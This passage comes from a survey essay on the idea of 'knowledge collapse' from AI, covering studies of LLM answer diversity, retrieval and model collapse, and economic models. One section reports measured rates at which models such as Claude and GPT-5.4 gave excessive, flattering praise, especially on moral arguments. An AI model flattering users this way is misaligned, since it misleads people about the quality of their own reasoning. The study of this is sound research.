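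The tradeoff comes partly from the scoring. A model that always stayed neutral would score zero on every action, so its scores could not match human ratings at all. Among the six models, however, those that engaged more often did not match human ratings more closely. Llama engaged most often and matched them least well, while Qwen engaged least often and matched them better than Llama, Gemini or Claude.

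Peterson argues more persuasively that no clear line separates politics from morality. When a user announced, "I'm overwhelmed and I'm just gonna be a feminist", Claude replied that it had no strong opinion on feminism. It then suggested counselling and advised against rash decisions, treating feminism as something to reconsider. Promoting an unreliable news source is also both a political and a moral choice, and a model that stays neutral about it arguably fails to uphold human values.

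### Later research on excessive praise

Peterson's scores do not show whether praise is deserved. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured this in newer models. They note that research on sycophancy, LLMs' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, had mostly looked at agreement and rarely measured praise directly.

Their method compares the praise in a reply with the amount the user has earned. Congratulating a five-year-old on a simple sum is reasonable, but the same words to an engineer are excessive. In simplified form, the warranted praise *W* and the excess are:

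*W* = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(*V* − *E*))

excess = max(0, *P* − *W*)

*V* is the quality of the user's contribution, *E* is the quality expected from that person, and *P* is the amount of praise in the reply. The S-shaped function σ stops *W* from growing without limit. Vennemeyer and colleagues set the other values (α, β₀ and β₁) from their own judgements of whether the praise in sample replies was excessive.

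By this measure, 12.0 percent of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, as did 15.1 percent from GPT-5.4, 29.0 percent from Qwen3 30B and 32.3 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Such praise was far more common when users offered moral arguments, appearing in 41.9 percent of Claude's replies and 53.9 percent of GPT-5.4's. Claude's rate was 1.3 percent on economics questions and 0.3 percent on chemistry questions. The models often described ordinary moral reasoning as unusually insightful.

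These rates are not comparable with Peterson's, because he counted all praise and criticism, and the users in his study announced plans instead of offering arguments. But the rates suggest that newer models praise too much most often on moral questions, where Peterson found that models had to judge users to match human values.

What counts as excessive is a matter of judgement. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two experienced schoolteachers to label replies independently, and the teachers agreed only moderately with each other and less with the researchers. The measure still predicted the teachers' labels better than GPT-5.4's direct judgements of the replies did.

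Adding "What do you think?" to a message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1 to 15.2 percent, and also raised the rates for the other three models. The statements in Peterson's experiments did not ask for an opinion, so his results may understate how much praise people receive when they ask a chatbot to assess their plans.

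## How others have used and tested the knowledge collapse idea, 2024 to 2026

Technology websites were among the first to cover Peterson's paper. Some researchers later measured how varied LLMs' answers are, and others simulated what happens when AI systems learn from AI-written text. None of these researchers measured whether people's own knowledge has narrowed, which is what Peterson's model predicts.

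### Press coverage and public statements

The Decoder's *To avoid AI-driven "knowledge collapse", humans must actively preserve specialized expertise* is a fairly careful summary. It gives both the "2.3 times" figure and the 20 percent discount behind it, and explains that people can limit the damage if they see enough value in diverse sources. But one of its headings calls cost "the driver of knowledge collapse", which leaves out the AI's narrowness. In the simulation, cheap AI did almost no harm unless it was also narrow. AI-SCHOLAR's *Danger Of "Collapse Of Knowledge" Caused By Evolution Of AI Technology* also notes that people who value rare knowledge may be able to prevent a collapse.

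Other coverage used more dramatic language than Peterson did. A HackerNoon article describes Peterson as warning of "an existential threat to innovation". An apparent repost of the article uses the phrase "civilization-level threat" and says the paper went viral on Reddit and Hacker News. Peterson himself lists lost innovation as one of several "significant effects" that a narrowing of knowledge would have, and the narrowing itself depends on certain conditions.

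There is no known interview or talk in which Peterson explains or defends the model. The Decoder quotes only the paper. Two web articles, *AI Knows Best—But Only If You Agree With It* and *How AI Is Narrowing Our View of the World*, are sections of the paper republished under new titles.

### Are LLMs' answers still narrow?

Peterson's simulation assumes that AI leaves out the tails. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) cite him and test that assumption on a large scale in *What and Whose Knowledge?* Their paper is apparently a revised version of *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

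They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Another LLM split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Wright and colleagues then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity:

*D* = exp(−∑ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ))

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. The formula turns Shannon's index, which Peterson had used for philosophers, into an effective number of different claims. For example, a hypothetical model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim takes up 85 percent of its output and the other three 5 percent each, it scores only about 1.8. It takes more answers to find a varied model's rare claims, so Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples to the same estimated completeness before comparing them.

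As in the earlier version, newer models gave more varied answers than older ones, but less varied than a web search (the top 40 Google results). Wright and colleagues call this increase in variety "a positive counter" to work such as Peterson's, but it did not appear in the Qwen family or at some model sizes. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. On country-specific topics, the models' answers resembled the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one.

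The comparison with search, which Peterson's own test lacked, supports his assumption that AI is narrower than a source it might replace. But the method counts distinct claims without checking whether they are true, so errors may make some models look more diverse.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) quote Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse in *Narrowing the Horizon* but do not test his model. They study which topics language models drop during post-training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. They asked 29 models 64 versions of a question about the best response to climate change, 50 times each. With an extra test of prompts that asked for brainstorming first, this produced 105,600 answers, which they sorted into 48 topics. They then estimated how post-training changed the odds that an answer would mention each topic.

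The study tested one subject-specific model, ClimateGPT, and reports that such models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives. Its baseline is the raw model, so it cannot show how AI answers compare with what people would otherwise read. It also notes that some narrowing is desirable, since post-training should remove toxic and inaccurate text.

### AI systems that learn from AI-written text

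Peterson suggested that the "generations" in his model could be layers of AI, each summarising the one before. Druck and Smith (2026) test something close to this in *RAG Collapse*, although they present their work as extending research on model collapse. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, an LLM looks up documents before it answers.

In one version of their experiment, Druck and Smith had a model answer the same question ten times using real web pages. They then had it turn one of its answers into an online article, replaced one of the original pages with that article, and repeated the process for up to 20 rounds. When asked about the best streamers on the video platform Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers. After five rounds, all ten answers named the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half the answers now appeared in all of them, and another who had appeared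 often no longer appeared.

Across three versions of the experiment, 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations ended with essentially the same response every time. A single self-written article could start this collapse, because the models cited their own writing more than other pages, even after Druck and Smith adjusted for quality. Without self-written articles, the answers did not collapse.

No new human writing entered the simulations, so the 79.6 percent figure is not a forecast for the real web. Peterson recommends that models retrieve original documents, and Wright and colleagues found that retrieval made answers more diverse. But the experiment suggests that this benefit may disappear if the model wrote the documents itself.

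Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, use the term "knowledge collapse", but their experiments concern model collapse and involve no people. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round of training, they pooled the copies' output and used it to train the next round. A single model was best at predicting human-written text in the first few rounds, but over all ten rounds a group of four did best. The sixteen-model group started badly because each model had little data, then improved. Using several AI systems with different training is therefore a possible remedy that Peterson did not model, since his simulation has only one AI.

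In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Nam Le mentions Peterson's argument in a single clause and does not test it. Le asks how much knowledge survives when each AI model learns partly from the last one:

*q*\* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − *u*))

Here *q*\* is the share of knowledge that survives in the long run. The chance that fresh human text supplies a given item of knowledge is φ, the chance that AI-written text passes the item on is σ, and the chance that the item goes out of date in each generation is *u*. In an invented case where φ is 0.4, σ is 0.8 and nothing goes out of date, about 77 percent of knowledge survives. Without fresh human text, φ is 0 and eventually no knowledge survives.

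Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then retrained it for twelve generations. When the model learned only from its own output, the training text kept 20 percent of its rare words. The text kept 49 percent when 10 percent of it was fresh, and 86 percent when half was fresh.

Le then adds people who can ask the model instead of finding things out themselves. If everyone asked, there would be no new knowledge and the answers would get worse, so someone must keep doing the work of learning. Peterson's model has a similar self-correction.

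### The Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different route to collapse. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how investments work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can take. People acquire both through the same effort, and some of the general knowledge they gain becomes available to everyone, as when a programmer who solves a rare bug posts the solution online.

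AI gives people advice about their own situation, so they make less effort and contribute less to the common stock. The stock changes as follows:

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + λ*Ie*ₜ) + Σ²

*X* measures how precise the community's general knowledge is, *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the size of the community that pools its knowledge, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. In an invented example, *X* starts at 4 and Σ² is 0.1. If people's combined effort adds 4, *X* rises to about 4.4. If AI advice reduces that contribution to 1, *X* falls to about 3.3.

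A smaller stock of general knowledge then makes effort less worthwhile, because knowing one's own situation is of little use without it. This can start a downward spiral, but only if people's effort responds very strongly to its rewards. The cost of effort in the model is *e*^α/α, and the basic version has a collapse trap only when α is below 1.25. Halving the benefit of each unit of effort halves effort when α is 2, but cuts it to 1/32 of its former level when α is 1.2. Above 1.25 there is no tipping point, but increasingly accurate AI still erodes general knowledge. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, gives professions with mandatory training as a case where effort is less likely to fall sharply.

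In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, more accurate AI advice makes people worse off in the long run past a certain point. They therefore consider temporarily halting AI advice to rebuild general knowledge, then permanently capping its accuracy. Better sharing of human knowledge always helps, but with diminishing returns: the level of AI accuracy a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of its size.

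The table compares the two mechanisms.

| | Peterson's model | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What AI provides | A cheaper but narrower sample of knowledge | Advice about a person's own situation |
| What people do less | Sample the full range of knowledge | Make the effort that also builds shared knowledge |
| When shared knowledge shrinks | Finding what is missing becomes more rewarding | Learning becomes less rewarding |
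| Why losses build up | New generations mistake what they inherit for all there is | The world changes and fewer people update the common stock |
| Effect of better AI | Less harm if it covers more of the tails | More harm once it is very accurate |

The difference in the third row is why Peterson's community can correct itself and the other may not. Peterson assumes that people are rewarded for improving public knowledge, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues assume that they gain nothing from contributing to it. In practice, a scientist gets credit for a discovery, but a programmer who answers a stranger's question gets little. Both mechanisms could operate at once, since they concern different things that AI provides.

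Acemoglu and colleagues do not list Peterson in their references, and the shared phrase "knowledge collapse" is not evidence that he influenced them. They describe their work as, "to the best of our knowledge, the first theoretical analysis" of collective learning in the presence of AI agents. Peterson had published a simulation of a community learning with AI almost two years earlier. Their claim may still hold narrowly, since his model has no personalised advice and relies on simulations instead of proofs.

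### Objections to the two models

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) credit Peterson with naming the problem earlier and raise five objections to the Acemoglu model. Four of these objections also apply, at least in part, to Peterson's model.

The most serious objection is that AI can produce general knowledge as well as repeat it. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues address this possibility in an extension of their model that lets AI add knowledge of its own. In that version, knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate AI advice still reduces it. But the extension keeps the AI's contribution fixed as its advice improves, and the outcome could be different if both improved together.

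Peterson's model is more open to criticism because its AI can only return samples from the middle of what is already known. The best defence is that the model represents a chatbot summarising existing knowledge rather than a research tool. That defence is weaker now that LLMs can also prove theorems, which Acemoglu and colleagues count as real novelty.

Another objection is that the result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which nobody has measured. Peterson's model does not include this quantity, but it has other unmeasured settings, including how fast people learn the value of rare knowledge and how much AI leaves out. One could defend both papers on the grounds that their results are conditional and show what researchers should measure.

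Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This finding fits the Acemoglu mechanism better than Peterson's because it measures how much people share, not how varied their contributions are. However, some of the discussion may have moved to private chats.

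Kallel and El Louadi also object that the division between general and context-specific knowledge is fixed, so the model cannot represent new kinds of skill that AI might create. Peterson does not use that division, but his "true" curve is also fixed. He could reply that new skills do not bring back neglected knowledge, though they might make up for some of the loss.

The historical objection applies equally to both models. People have feared for human knowledge since Plato's Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and those fears mostly proved wrong. The best reply comes from Kallel and El Louadi, who argue that earlier tools stored or spread the results of thinking, whereas AI can replace the reasoning. Peterson can add that some knowledge did disappear, such as how to make Roman concrete.

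Their last objection, that no company will deliberately make its AI less accurate, does not apply to Peterson's proposals. He asks for more varied answers and support for specialised knowledge, which developers and governments could provide without making AI less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that better sharing of human knowledge also helps in their model, and Kallel and El Louadi prefer that remedy too.

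Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises Acemoglu and colleagues for modelling people as identical and generations as not overlapping. The people in Peterson's model differ in ability or optimism, but his generational rule also leaves no older people to tell the young what they are missing. Adding older people would probably slow the narrowing of knowledge, though only if the young listened.
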